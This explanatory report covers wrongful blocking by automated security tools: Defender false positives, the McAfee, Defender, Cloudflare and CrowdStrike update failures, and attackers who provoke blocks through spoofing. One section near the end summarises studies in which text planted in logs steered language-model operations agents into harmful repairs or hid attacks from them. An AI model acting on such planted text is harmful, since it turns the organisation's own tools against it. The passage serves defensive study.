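Microsoft suggests that waiting for a person could have led to stolen passwords. This is possible, since even an analyst who responded in 15 minutes would have given the intruder about seven times as long as Defender did. Ben Bredenkamp, the chief information officer of QI Group, said the isolation let his team concentrate on the cause of the incident instead of hurrying to contain it. Neither he nor Microsoft says how many workstations Defender has isolated at QNET, or how many of those turned out to be clean.

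### Mistakes in public view

Public reports that attack disruption contained the wrong account or machine are very hard to find. Some mistakes should occur even at 99% precision, but customers have little reason to publish them, as with mistaken resets.

The closest well-known case involved a different Microsoft feature, which looks for leaked passwords. In April 2025 it locked users out at many companies over a holiday weekend. Field Effect, a security company, reports that defenders spent hours resetting accounts before Microsoft confirmed that no passwords had leaked and traced the alerts to an internal problem with sign-in tokens. The episode is not evidence of how precise attack disruption is, but it shows that many errors can happen at once, so a hundred wrong actions in 10,000 might be spread across a hundred companies over a year or all affect one company in a single morning.

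An attacker can also provoke a block on purpose, as Enriquez (2026) warns in *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption*. Such a block could even count as correct in a precision figure, because an attacker was present.

### What outside tests have measured

MITRE, a nonprofit research organisation, stages attacks on a test network and publishes how each security product responds, without ranking the products. MITRE (2024) tested 19 vendors, including Microsoft, and for the first time recorded false positives. Palo Alto Networks' *The Essential Guide to the 2024 MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* gives the size of the test:

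| Part of the test | Malicious actions | Legitimate actions | What counted as a false positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 80, in 16 steps | 20 | An alert |
| Protection | 21, in 10 steps | 28 | A block |

The protection part consisted of short sequences. Forrester's *Don't Trust Vendor Claims About Getting 100% On The MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* describes one that mixed ordinary activity, such as a remote-desktop session and a file transfer, with an attack that packed up data and sent it out. A product that blocked the whole sequence would have stopped the theft but also interrupted administrators' daily work.

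The results varied widely. William Booth, who runs the tests, said in CyberScoop's *Latest round of MITRE ATT&CK evaluations put cybersecurity products through rigors* that some vendors detected every attack but had a false positive rate of 90%. Zugec (2024), in *The Numbers Game*, reported that his own company, Bitdefender, had six false positives in the detection tests.

Microsoft says that Defender blocked only malicious activity in this test. But a chart from Palo Alto Networks, a competitor, appears to show that Defender stopped only three of the ten attack steps in the protection part. Palo Alto Networks also calculates, in *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* (2025), that the tested products as a group blocked attacks less than half the time in nearly every phase.

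Microsoft rejects the protection test as unrealistic. MITRE began the sequences with a highly privileged user and programs signed by a trusted certificate, a combination Microsoft says it sees on thousands of healthy machines every day. Microsoft argues that Defender had no good reason to block without earlier signs that someone had stolen the account or the certificate. It also says that following the test's recommendations would cause outages for customers.

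Microsoft has an interest in dismissing a poor result, but Forrester, a research firm, partly agrees with its objection. Forrester considers short sequences useful for testing each stage of an attack, but says it is unrealistic to expect a product to block all of them because some of the actions are harmless in isolation. Short sequences also limit what the result can show about attack disruption, which works by combining evidence from a whole incident, because they provide little evidence to combine.

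Even with no wrong blocks among the 28 legitimate actions in MITRE's test, the false positive rate could still be about 3/28, or 11%, by the rule used earlier for AAA Washington. When attacks are rare, even a much lower rate makes most alarms false. Zugec adds that the planted events reveal only some of the false positives a product would generate. Vendors also knew that the test was coming and had a day to adjust their products after the detection part. The test can therefore expose a product that blocks legitimate actions indiscriminately, but it is far too small to confirm a precision of 99%.

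The next round, in 2025, tested wrongful blocking more directly. One of its seven protection tests consisted entirely of legitimate activity, so any block was a mistake. Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* reports that products from three of the 11 vendors, Cybereason, Cynet and Sophos, blocked some of it. Microsoft isn't on MITRE's list of participants, so this round provides no outside evidence about Defender.

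MITRE dropped another of the seven tests, in which an attacker changed which outside systems a company trusts to confirm its users' identities. According to Forrester, the attack was hard to tell apart from legitimate administrative work. Defender has to make the same kind of distinction before it disables an administrator's account.

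## Faulty updates that blocked legitimate work at many customers at once

Security products need new information about attacks every day, and some need it every few minutes. Vendors usually send it to all their customers at about the same time, so a mistake in one update can produce the same wrong decision on every computer that receives it. McAfee's antivirus program disabled thousands of computers this way in 2010. Faulty updates also caused errors in Microsoft Defender in 2023 and Cloudflare's bot detection in 2025.

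### McAfee, April 2010

McAfee released definition file 5958 at 6 a.m. Pacific time on 21 April 2010, according to a company statement in Krebs on Security (2010). Antivirus programs use the patterns in a definition file to recognise malware. McAfee had added a pattern for W32/Wecorl.a, a new threat that attacked critical Windows system files. But the pattern also matched svchost.exe, a legitimate program that runs many Windows background services.

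McAfee's antivirus program quarantined svchost.exe on computers with Windows XP Service Pack 3, moving the file to a place where Windows couldn't run it. The computers then restarted repeatedly or lost their network connections. Virus Bulletin's *McAfee offers payments to cover FP cleanup costs* (2010) reports that the fault apparently occurred only with a scan setting that was off by default. If so, it affected customers who had chosen to scan more than the default settings required.

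Many organisations distributed definition files through ePolicy Orchestrator, McAfee's central management server. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which collects reports of security problems, said the server appeared to have spread the bad file faster. The server couldn't reverse the damage, because the affected computers were no longer on the network.

About a third of Rhode Island's hospitals postponed elective surgery and stopped treating emergency patients without traumas, according to a same-day news report republished by Fox News (2015). Kentucky's state police had to shut down the computers in their patrol cars. The University of Calgary told the Red Deer Advocate that the update had affected between 1,500 and 2,000 of its computers.

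The number of computers affected is uncertain. CRN's *McAfee Revises Statement On Affected Users In Antivirus Update Flap* reports that McAfee first said the incident had affected less than 0.5% of its enterprise accounts, then revised that statement. McAfee refused to say how many computers were affected. IEEE Spectrum's *McAfee To Pay Reasonable Expenses For Fixing Last Week's False Positive Gaffe* mentions guesses of up to 300,000 and says that McAfee protected 60 million business users. Since 300,000 is 0.5% of 60 million, the guess may have been calculated from those two figures. If so, it is a poor estimate, because one account can cover a single office or a whole university.

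In Cyber Defense Magazine's *CDM Exclusive Future of- Cybersecurity Whitepaper with Dr. David G. DeWalt* (2018), Dave DeWalt, McAfee's chief executive at the time of the update, recalled that the file had disabled every computer at 1,672 companies in 16 minutes. The paper is promotional, and "every computer" is hard to reconcile with a fault that occurred only on one version of Windows with an unusual setting.

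Recovery was slow because technicians had to visit the computers. Peter Juvinall, a systems administrator at Illinois State University, said he had first thought a virus was causing the restarts. Once his colleagues identified the update as the cause, they stopped further downloads and went from machine to machine. McAfee warned anyone who saw the false detection not to restart, according to ABC11's *McAfee issues manual fix*. By early Thursday it had released a tool that suppressed the detection and restored svchost.exe, and it mailed the software to customers whose computers couldn't download it.

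McAfee blamed a recent change to its test environment. 404 Tech Support's *Follow-up* (2010), written by an administrator whose organisation had thousands of affected computers, gives more detail from a briefing by a McAfee engineer. A colleague had altered the test environment to match that of a government defence customer, and nobody had restored the standard one. The change hid the problem with Windows XP Service Pack 3. McAfee also could not quickly withdraw the definition file, because it had copied the file to many download servers.

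McAfee planned to test each new file in its main laboratory, a second laboratory and on its IT department's computers. It would also let customers submit a copy of their standard installation for testing, and give its products a list of system files they must not remove. Home users could claim reasonable repair costs, and businesses could get a free year of automated "health checks". DeWalt expected the episode to cost the company at least one or two cents a share, according to CRN's *McAfee Q1 Profits Decrease On Delayed Deals, Botched Antivirus Update*.

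### Microsoft Defender, January 2023

Defender's attack surface reduction rules block behaviour that attackers often use. They are separate from attack disruption and don't wait for evidence from a whole incident. One rule stops macros (small programs inside Office documents) from calling Windows functions directly.

On Friday, 13 January 2023, an update caused this rule to match ordinary shortcuts, the small files that open an application from the Start menu, taskbar or desktop. Defender deleted the shortcuts. The applications were still installed, but users couldn't start them in the usual way, and some programs gave errors because they depended on the shortcut's location. The fault could affect any application, although the rule concerned only Office macros.

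The deletions began at 08:51 UTC, early in the European working day, according to Microsoft's service messages, which the cloud services provider AppRiver (2023) reposted. Microsoft finished releasing a corrected update at 18:03, just over nine hours later. In the meantime, it advised administrators to switch the rule to audit mode, which stopped the deletions but left dangerous macros unblocked. Customers who already had the rule in audit mode, or had never turned it on, had nothing deleted.

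The corrected update didn't restore the deleted shortcuts. Woodgate (2023), in *Recovering from Attack Surface Reduction rule shortcut deletions*, published Microsoft's recovery scripts, which had reached version 5.0 by 23 January. The scripts could recreate Start menu links for a "significant sub-set" of the affected applications, and later versions also looked for lost files in the backup copies that Windows keeps. ITPro's *Microsoft releases scripts to restore shortcuts deleted in faulty Windows Defender update* reports that some administrators had trouble with the scripts and wrote their own. Customers with Defender's more expensive licences could run a search to list the affected machines, while the others had to check each machine with a script.

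Microsoft promised better testing and deployment, faster detection of similar faults, and safeguards to stop the rule from removing files it wasn't meant to cover. Microsoft didn't explain in its messages how the faulty logic passed testing, or give the number of affected machines or deleted shortcuts.

### Cloudflare, 18 November 2025

Cloudflare runs a network that sits between websites and their visitors. Its proxy, the software that handles each request, filters out attacks and passes legitimate traffic to the site. Its Bot Management product uses a machine-learned model to score every request by how likely it is that a person, rather than a program, sent it. Customers can write rules that block requests with low scores.

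The model needs a file that lists its features, the characteristics of a request that it uses to make a prediction. Cloudflare rebuilt this file every five minutes and sent it to its whole network so that the model could keep up with new bots. Cloudflare (2025) traced the outage to a change in the permissions of the database that produced the file. The query that retrieved the feature names did not specify which part of the database to search. The change gave it access to the underlying copies of the tables it had been reading, so it listed features more than once.

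The proxy could load at most 200 features, a limit that let it reserve memory in advance. It normally used about 60, and the faulty file had more than 200. The number of features must therefore have more than tripled, although Cloudflare says that the file doubled in size.

Cloudflare was moving customers from an old proxy to a new one. The new proxy hit the limit, stopped with an unhandled error and returned an error page. The old proxy kept running but gave every request a score of zero. Customers on the old proxy who blocked low-scoring requests therefore blocked real people, while those who didn't use the scores were unaffected.

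| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:05 | Cloudflare changes the database permissions |
| 11:28 | Customers' visitors get the first errors |
| 11:31 | An automated test detects the problem |
| 13:05 | Engineers move two internal services to an older proxy, which reduces the damage |
| 14:24 | They stop the creation and distribution of new feature files |
| 14:30 | A good file reaches the network and most traffic recovers |
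| 17:06 | All services are working again |

The main outage lasted about three hours by this timeline. Cloudflare's own text gives the start as 11:20, and ThousandEyes (2025), which measures internet services from outside, saw failures from about 11:30.

The diagnosis took so long partly because the network kept recovering. Cloudflare was changing the database one part at a time, so a query might produce a good file or a bad one depending on which part it reached. Every five minutes the whole network could fail or recover, which looked like an attack. Cloudflare's status page, which ran on another company's equipment, also went down by coincidence, and some engineers suspected a huge denial-of-service attack.

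Customers could turn off a bot rule that was blocking real visitors, but many couldn't reach the control panel because its login page relied on another Cloudflare product that had also failed. Only customers who were already logged in, or had set up access for their own programs, could make the change. Sites that bypass Cloudflare lose its filtering. Krebs on Security (2025) suggested that companies review what they had done to get around the outage, including who had approved emergency routing changes and whether anyone planned to reverse them.

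Cloudflare published the cause and a detailed timeline within a day, but not how many people its customers' bot rules turned away. Those people may have assumed that the site had blocked them intentionally, while visitors who saw an error page knew that something had broken.

### Why CrowdStrike's failure belongs here

On 19 July 2024 an update from CrowdStrike, a US security company, crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines. This is the best-known failure of a security update, but it was not caused by a false positive.

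The update contained new rules for the Falcon sensor, CrowdStrike's endpoint agent, to help it observe possible new attack techniques. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the definition of this type of rule listed 21 input fields, but the agent's code supplied only 20. Earlier rules accepted any value in the 21st field, so the agent never had to read it. One of the new rules required a particular value there, and when the agent tried to check it, it read memory past the end of the list of inputs. This code ran in the kernel, the core of the operating system, so the error crashed all of Windows on the affected machine.

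False positive rates and precision figures don't include this kind of crash, because the agent hadn't reached a verdict on any file, connection or account. Human-confirmation mode couldn't have prevented it, because there was no proposed action for a person to approve.

The crash does resemble the other incidents in how the update spread. CrowdStrike tested new versions of the agent in stages, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind, as many careful ones did. But the new rules arrived through a separate channel, which this choice did not affect, according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). A machine with an older agent still received the file if it was online and running version 7.11 or later.

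CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. This protected machines that hadn't yet received it but didn't repair those that had already crashed. The number of connected Windows agents didn't return to about 99% of its earlier level until 29 July.

Cloudflare's outage involved both kinds of failure, caused by the same file. The error pages came from a software fault, as CrowdStrike's crashes did, while the zero scores led to blocks on legitimate visitors.

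### Why one mistake reaches so many customers

Mistakes caused by local circumstances tend to be spread out. The mail server in Victoria and the WatchGuard customer whose laptops couldn't print each had a problem that one administrator could investigate. A faulty central update causes errors at many separate installations at once. An average error rate doesn't show whether errors were spread out or simultaneous.

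Suppose a product has 1,000 customers, and each has a 1% chance per year of a mistake that stops its computers. An average of ten customers a year are affected, whether or not the mistakes are independent. If they are independent, the number is about ten each year and rarely exceeds 20. If every mistake comes from a shared update, nothing happens in 99 years out of 100, and all 1,000 customers stop work in the remaining year.

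If errors come from updates, a clean record is also weaker evidence of reliability, because the *n* in the 3/*n* rule used for AAA Washington should count updates rather than actions. A million correct actions since the last update show very little about what the next update will do. Even 1,000 updates without a serious fault are compatible with a fault rate of 0.3%, which is about one serious fault a year for a product updated daily.

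Repairs take longer too, because everyone needs the same help at once. If a technician needs 20 minutes to repair a computer by hand, ten technicians would need about 67 hours of continuous work to repair 2,000, roughly the number the University of Calgary reported. Neighbouring organisations can't lend staff if they have the same problem, and a hospital can't easily send patients to another one that runs the same antivirus program.

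Local settings protected some customers in these incidents, either by stopping the product from acting on the faulty rule or by limiting where the update was installed. Audit mode kept shortcuts from being deleted in 2023, and McAfee customers who kept the default scan setting were apparently unaffected. One administrator who commented at the SANS Internet Storm Center avoided the McAfee fault by sending each update file to a small pilot group first, then to larger groups.

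Requiring a person to approve each action offers less protection. In April 2010, an approver would have seen a familiar product identify a named virus on hundreds of computers, which looks like an outbreak. Even Juvinall, who knew his own network, first suspected a virus. An approver who tried the action on one computer and saw it fail would have saved the rest, but one who feared an outbreak might have approved all the actions at once.

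Approval would have been even less useful at Cloudflare. Its customers had already decided to block low-scoring requests, which was reasonable as long as the scores were meaningful. The update changed what a score meant without changing any customer's rules. Customers also could not have had a person review each visitor.

### Failing open and failing closed

A security product that breaks can fail open and let through the activity it can no longer judge, or fail closed and stop it. Cloudflare's services did both on 18 November:

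| Service | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New proxy | It returned an error instead of passing on the request | Closed to people and bots alike |
| Old proxy | It passed on the request with a score of zero | Open, except at sites that blocked low scores |
| Access, which checks users before they reach a company's applications | Most new logins failed, but existing sessions continued | Closed to most new users |
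| Email Security | It lost one source of information about senders but kept delivering mail | Open, with weaker spam detection |

The old proxy shows that the choice between failing open and failing closed can be hidden in a default value. Its software did not stop traffic itself, but its default was zero, the value that customers' rules treated as most suspicious, so the two together failed closed. A default at the other end of the scale would have let in every visitor and every bot, including those that try stolen passwords.

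Whether a security product should fail open, letting everyone in, or fail closed, shutting everyone out, depends on the service. If the bot filter on a news site breaks for three hours, the publisher probably loses little by letting everyone in, but it loses three hours of readers by shutting everyone out. Cloudflare Access protects companies' internal applications, so failing open could have given strangers a way in. Users whose logins failed lost working time, but Cloudflare notes that none of them reached the application behind the login page.

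The proxy could also have kept using the previous feature file, which Cloudflare now calls "fail stale". With a file from ten minutes earlier, the model would have missed only the newest changes in bot behaviour. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026), a report on its repairs after the outage, says that the company's systems now try the last good configuration first. If there isn't one, they fail open or closed as engineers have decided for each case, and Bot Management fails open.

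Failing stale, which means continuing to use the last working file, works well when the proxy can tell that a new file is unreadable or too large. It would not have helped with McAfee's definition file, because the file was readable and the antivirus program was working as designed when it removed svchost.exe.

### Remedies and what they cost

All these vendors could have stopped the faults earlier by releasing the update to a small group first. Cloudflare already released software this way, starting with its employees and then its free customers. But Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) acknowledges that the company had not done the same for configuration changes, which reached its data centres in hundreds of cities within seconds. A system called Snapstone now releases these changes in stages, monitors the result and automatically reverses a change if something breaks. CrowdStrike now also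 releases its detection rules in stages and lets customers choose when and where to install them.

The first group must include machines on which the fault can appear. If a fault affects 0.5% of machines, a random group of 100 will miss it 61% of the time, because

0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61

With 1,000 machines the chance falls below 1%. A vendor's own computers are a convenient first group, but they aren't a random sample. If none of them had the macro rule in block mode, they would not have lost any shortcuts. The vendor also has to choose measurements that would reveal the fault. A crashed machine is easy to notice because it stops reporting, but a machine without shortcuts still looks healthy. CrowdStrike therefore watches for sudden increases in detections as well as crashes.

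Each stage also delays the full release. Suppose a vendor that protects one million machines sends an update to 1% of them, waits an hour, extends it to 10%, waits another hour and then releases it to everyone. Suppose also that one update in 1,000 disables every machine it reaches, and that the first group always reveals the fault. The one-in-1,000 rate roughly matches McAfee's record, since 404 Tech Support recalled one such disaster in about four years of almost daily updates.

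Staging spares 990,000 machines when an update is faulty, so it avoids an average of 990 disabled machines per update. Against this, 990,000 machines go without the new protection for the first hour and 900,000 for the second. If an infected machine costs ten times as much as a disabled one, the result depends on how fast the attack spreads:

| Unprotected machines infected per hour | Extra infections during staging | Their cost, in disabled machines | Disabled machines avoided | Better choice |
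|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 19 | 190 | 990 | Release in stages |
| 0.1% | 1,890 | 18,900 | 990 | Release at once |

The two choices break even when the attack infects about 50 in every million unprotected machines per hour. Most new malware probably spreads more slowly than that through any one vendor's customers, so staging should be the normal practice except against a fast worm. The vendor may not know how fast the attack is spreading when it has to decide, but it can shorten the stages. Ten-minute waits cut the extra infections to a sixth and might well have been long enough to notice computers that crashed or kept restarting, though a subtler fault could get through.

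Customers can stage updates themselves. At the briefing that 404 Tech Support attended, McAfee advised customers to delay each file or test it on a sample of computers first. The administrator asked, "What happens if everybody delays?" A delay protects a customer only if somebody else installs the file early and reports the problem. Testing on a sample avoids this dependence on others, but staff had to approve each file by hand, and McAfee released files at irregular times. Administrators asked for a feature that would hold a file in the test group for perhaps four hours and then release it automatically.

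Vendors can also test every update against a collection of known good files. This takes little effort for Windows system files, because all customers have nearly the same ones. It works less well for programs that companies write for themselves, so McAfee offered to test customers' standard installations.

A list of files that the product must never remove gives further protection against faulty updates. But W32/Wecorl.a attacked system files, so it could have hidden in svchost.exe if a product trusted every file with that name. ITBusiness.ca reports that McAfee planned to compare a file's digital fingerprint with a database. An altered copy has a different fingerprint, so it gets no protection. Fingerprints don't help when malware injects itself into the running program without changing the file, as often happens with svchost.exe.

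Another safeguard is to limit how many machines one action can affect. A university with 5,000 computers could let its antivirus program quarantine the same file on 20 of them and then require approval for the rest. With such a limit, the McAfee fault would have disabled 20 computers before someone could review it. But a real worm on 2,000 computers would keep running on 1,980 of them until someone gave approval. The university could reduce that risk by applying the limit only to files that had been on its computers for months, since a file that arrived on 2,000 machines this morning is more suspicious. No limit on actions would have prevented CrowdStrike's crashes, because the agent crashed before it took any action.

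A vendor can limit how many customers a fault affects by dividing them into groups. Cloudflare now runs separate copies of some services for different groups and releases new versions to free customers first, so they bear more of the risk than paying customers.

Finally, vendors and customers need a recovery method that they have tested under the conditions in which they will use it. McAfee's management server could restore an earlier definition file, but only on computers it could reach. Microsoft's correction stopped Defender from deleting shortcuts but did not restore those already deleted. If Defender had quarantined the shortcuts instead, the next update could have put them back. A local copy of the last good rules would also let a machine recover without the network, as long as it could still start.

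Cloudflare had another outage on 5 December 2025, before it had finished its repairs. To quickly protect customers from a serious flaw in React, a widely used tool for building websites, it had begun letting its firewall examine more of each request, in stages (Cloudflare, 2025). An internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger amount, so engineers turned the tool off through the system that changes the whole network within seconds. They followed the standard procedure for using a kill switch, an emergency control that disables a misbehaving rule. But nobody had used the switch on that type of rule before, and it exposed a bug that had gone unnoticed for years. Sites that carried about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic returned errors for 25 minutes.

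The protection against React attacks was urgent, but turning off the testing tool was not. Cloudflare later concluded that near-instant changes are useful in many cases but "rarely necessary". A vendor could therefore keep a fast route for updates against attacks that are already spreading and release all other updates in stages. It would have to test the fast route regularly, because otherwise the route would be used only in emergencies.

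To decide which updates to fast-track, a vendor needs to know how many attacks its newest update stops in its first hours. The administrator at 404 Tech Support wanted this figure in 2010, because his organisation rushed out a new file almost every day without knowing how many detections depended on it. A four-hour wait loses very little protection if the newest file accounts for only a handful of detections, but a high number would justify accepting some of the risk of a faulty update.

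## Attackers who provoke a block

The wrong blocks described so far were accidents, but an attacker can also cause one on purpose by making an innocent party look hostile to the defender's security product. The product then cuts that party off, so the attacker may not need to break into anything.

Account lockout is an everyday example. To stop people from guessing passwords, many organisations lock an account after a set number of wrong attempts, such as five. Because the system counts wrong passwords without identifying who entered them, anyone who knows the username can keep entering wrong passwords until the account locks and its owner can't sign in.

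### An early warning

Ptacek and Newsham (1998), in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, described how an attacker could make a network intrusion detection system block an innocent machine. Some products could already close connections or change a router's filters when they detected an attack. But a sender can put almost any source address on a packet, and many attacks work even if the attacker never receives a reply. A product that blocks the apparent source then blocks whichever machine the attacker impersonated. Their example was a network's DNS servers, which translate names into addresses. If those are blocked, people on the network can reach very little.

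The harm depends on how the product responds. An attacker can trick a product that only closes connections into closing legitimate ones, but this seldom affects a whole network unless the connections carry routing information. If the product rewrites router filters, the attacker can use it to cut off an essential server completely. Ptacek and Newsham concluded that some kinds of attack may never justify an automatic countermeasure, because anyone can fake them. They based this on reasoning, as their tests of four commercial products checked whether each one reported an attack, but not whether it could be made to block a bystander.

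Provoked blocks also undermine the cost rule used earlier for approvals. Suppose a company has 1,000 laptops and one payment server, and that isolating a machine by mistake costs $200 for a laptop and $500,000 for the server. If mistakes fall on machines at random, the average mistake costs about $700. An attacker would provoke a block on the server, which costs about 700 times as much, and might wait for the busiest shopping day of the year. Precision measured when nobody was trying to cause errors is therefore of little use in estimating this risk.

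### Turning national filters against bystanders

The best measurements come from internet censorship. Several governments filter the traffic that crosses their borders. When a filter detects a forbidden request, such as one for a banned website, it forges resets or drops the packets. Some filters then keep blocking traffic between the same two machines for a while, even if it contains nothing forbidden. In *Your Censor is My Censor* (2021), Bock, Bharadwaj and colleagues tested whether an outsider could use this "residual censorship" against machines that had sent no forbidden requests.

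An outside attacker sends a forbidden request that appears to come from the victim, and the filter blocks the victim from reaching the server. This worked because the filters acted without checking for a complete TCP handshake. The handshake should make such forgery difficult, since the server replies to the claimed address and a forger elsewhere never sees the reply. Requiring a complete handshake would be hard for a national filter because traffic often leaves a country by one route and enters by another, so a single filtering device may receive only half of the exchange.

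The researchers first measured the blocks from machines inside five countries by sending forbidden requests and then innocent ones. In India the filter stopped the forbidden requests but not the innocent ones that followed, and in Russia they couldn't trigger any filtering, which left China, Iran and Kazakhstan. They then sent forged traffic from a University of Washington server that sends forged packets only to recipients who have agreed to it. They controlled all the machines they targeted, including 17 "victims" in places from Sydney to Virginia, and repeated each attack 20 times.

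| Country | Forbidden traffic | How long the block lasted | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Unencrypted web request | About 90 seconds | 0% to 100%, depending on the locations |
| China | Encrypted connection that also hides the site's name | 2 to 3 minutes | 0% to 100%, depending on the locations |
| Iran | Web request, encrypted or not | 3 minutes, occasionally about 5 | 100% for every victim |
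| Kazakhstan | Unencrypted web request | 2 minutes | 100% for eight victims, 0% for the other eight |
| Kazakhstan | Encrypted web request | 2 minutes | 100% for every victim |

An attacker can renew these short blocks indefinitely. In Iran and Kazakhstan, any further matching packet from the victim also restarted the timer. Computers automatically resend packets that get no answer, so the victim's own retries prolonged the block. Bock and colleagues estimated that an attacker could keep a victim permanently blocked from one service with less than 2 megabits per second of traffic, which many home connections can supply.

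The unencrypted tests that failed in Kazakhstan probably did so because the forged traffic and the victim's own traffic went through different devices that didn't share their records. For every victim whose unencrypted test failed, the two joined the same route only after passing the filter. The researchers could not explain why the encrypted version still worked for those victims.

The study had only one or two machines in each filtering country, so its success rates may not hold elsewhere in those countries. The attack is also limited in practice because the attacker needs a network that lets out traffic with forged addresses, must usually be on the same side of the filter as the victim, and can't see whether the block worked. In Iran and Kazakhstan, each block covered a single combination of addresses and ports, so cutting off all contact between two machines was infeasible. A December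 2020 scan found broader lasting blocks in 33 countries, but the team didn't test whether forged traffic could trigger them.

Bock and colleagues also write on their project page that they knew of no real-world use of the attack, although it would be extremely hard to detect. They reported the problem to several national response teams and never heard back.

A newer Chinese filter, which began blocking QUIC connections to certain sites in April 2024, has the same flaw. *Exposing and Circumventing SNI-based QUIC Censorship of the Great Firewall of China* (2025) showed that an attacker could use it to block UDP traffic between machines of the attacker's choice. According to the study's conference slides, the researchers reported the flaw to China's national response team and got no reply. The filter later switched from blocking in both directions to blocking in only one, but the attack still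 worked from inside China.

### Provoked blocks outside the laboratory

People have provoked real blocks too. In 2014 the developers of VPN Gate, a service for getting around censorship, noticed that China's filter was copying their published list of servers and blocking every address on it. Bock and colleagues recount that the developers then added unrelated addresses to the list. For two days they could choose which addresses China blocked, until the filter began checking that each one belonged to a VPN server.

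In October 2024 an attacker targeted Tor, a network of volunteer-run relays that hides its users' locations. According to the Tor Project's account, *Defending the Tor network* (gus, 2024), the attacker scanned machines across the internet with packets that appeared to come from Tor's servers. The scans set off automated complaints to the companies that hosted those servers. Some hosts suspended relays or blocked the servers that maintain Tor's list of relays. The Tor Project and outside helpers traced the forged packets and had the source shut down on 7 November.

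The damage was small. A few relays went offline temporarily, and Tor's users noticed nothing, but relay operators had to answer the complaints and get their accounts restored. According to gus, some of the people involved made the effects worse by refusing to investigate.

### What carries over to a company's product

Like a national filter, a company's security product may act on a single suspicious event, trust the address on a packet and continue blocking after the event is over. Bock, Alaraj and colleagues found in a companion study that attackers could also misuse ordinary firewalls and intrusion prevention systems to flood a victim with traffic. The study doesn't show how easily an attacker could make these products block someone.

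A company is in some respects better placed than a national censor. It can usually arrange to see both directions of its own connections, so it can require a complete handshake. It may also have agents on its machines that can confirm what a network sensor reports. It also has a strong reason to fix the problem, because a wrong block stops its own work, whereas a censor loses little when two foreigners can't reach each other.

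Security products are worse off than the filters in other respects. The filters blocked one pair of machines for a few minutes, while a security product may isolate a server from everything or disable an account until someone restores it. An intruder who controls a laptop inside the company also doesn't need to forge traffic. They can use the laptop to attack another machine openly, in the hope that the product isolates it, or misuse a stolen administrator's account until the product disables it. The product would have correctly detected misuse of the account, but the administrator would lose access during the attack.

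### Text planted for a language model

Some newer products use a language model to read logs and choose a response. Logs record what outsiders send, including the usernames they try and the web addresses they request, so an attacker can write text that the model will later read as evidence.

Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, in *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (2026), tested agents that diagnose and repair faults in computer systems. In 90% of 180 trials on three test applications, planted text led the agents to choose the harmful repair the researchers wanted. One such repair replaced a program with an older version that had known security flaws. GPT-4o chose the harmful repair in 96% of its trials and the newer GPT-4.1 in 84%. Both models are old by late-2026 standards, and current ones may do better.

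In a separate test, ordinary prompt injections, which try to replace the model's task with the attacker's, all failed. In more than half of those runs, the agent recognised that someone was attacking the application. It was much worse at rejecting a false but plausible explanation of the fault. The results show that an attacker can steer such agents, but none of the harmful repairs was a block, so it remains unclear how often an agent would isolate an innocent machine.

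*Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) lists getting the system to act against a harmless machine among an attacker's goals. The paper's model can only choose from a fixed list of actions, such as blocking an address or disabling a user. Other software checks the details and writes the command. In a live test with 54 alerts, the model proposed 41 actions, all of which needed a person's approval. For simulated password guessing, it proposed blocking the right address 36 times. For a misused account, it suggested blocking an address and never proposed disabling the account.

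The checks that Koutidis and colleagues describe reject a target in the wrong format, but the address of an innocent server has the right format. They therefore overstate the protection when they present the checks as a barrier to provoked actions, though they acknowledge that an attacker could still influence the choice of action and target.

Planted text can also prevent a block that should happen. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) added misleading text to logs of attacks and asked GPT-4o-mini to classify them, summarise them or recommend a response. On average, the text hid or played down the attack 26.6% of the time without defences and 11.8% with the strongest defence tested. The logs were synthetic, and the model could not take action itself. Still, a safeguard that makes a model more reluctant to block could help an attacker who is trying to avoid being blocked.

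### Safeguards and what they cost

The simplest safeguard against forged addresses is to act only after a connection is completed. The forged packets in the Tor incident were only connection requests, so systems with this rule would not have sent complaints about them. The rule adds a delay of at least one round trip, perhaps a tenth of a second between continents, and the product must monitor traffic in both directions. It also prevents automatic blocking of real scans that never complete a connection and of UDP floods, since UDP has no handshake. Ptacek and Newsham warned that an attacker may still get around the rule if the product tracks handshakes carelessly. The rule does not help against an intruder who uses a real machine inside the network.

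Hosting companies would stop the attack closer to its source if they better filtered out packets with spoofed source addresses, but a potential victim can't make every host do this. A reply to Gus's post *Tor relays source IPs spoofed to mass-scan port 22* pointed out that the attack needs only one host that lets its customers send packets under any address.

A company can also exempt essential addresses and accounts, such as its DNS servers and its payment provider, from automatic blocks, though any exemption reduces protection. Kang, Yun and Choi (2026), in *SecODD*, propose graded limits. In their example, an agent may isolate test machines without approval, needs two people's approval to act on customer-facing services, and may never revoke credentials across a whole organisation. They illustrate the scheme with invented scenarios and don't measure how much it reduces protection. Getting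 two approvals also takes longer than getting one, especially at night.

Limits on the duration of blocks help only if the attacker can't keep renewing them. Suppose a product blocks a machine for one hour and must then wait four hours before it may block that machine again. With a block of length *b* and a waiting period of length *w*, an attacker can keep the machine offline for at most

*b* / (*b* + *w*) = 1 / (1 + 4) = 20%

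of the time. But a real intruder on that machine gets four hours without an automatic block unless a person steps in. The timer should also ignore the blocked machine's attempts to reconnect, unlike the ones in Iran and Kazakhstan.

Koutidis and colleagues use such waiting periods and also cap the number of actions in each cycle. The cap limits both provoked blocks and the damage from a faulty update, but an attacker could use up the allowed actions with fake attacks before starting the real one. Ptacek and Newsham described the same trick in 1998, when routers had room for only a limited number of filters. A company can reserve some of the allowed actions for its most important machines and call a person when the product nears the cap.

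Requiring independent evidence is the most general safeguard, and it ended the VPN Gate developers' control over China's filter. For example, a product might isolate a machine only if a network sensor and an agent on the machine both report an attack. The attacker must not be able to influence both sources with a single action, so two log entries caused by the same forged request count as one. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) separates the cloud log fields that the provider fills in from those that the visitor supplies. Its prototype uses only the provider's fields to decide what to look up next.

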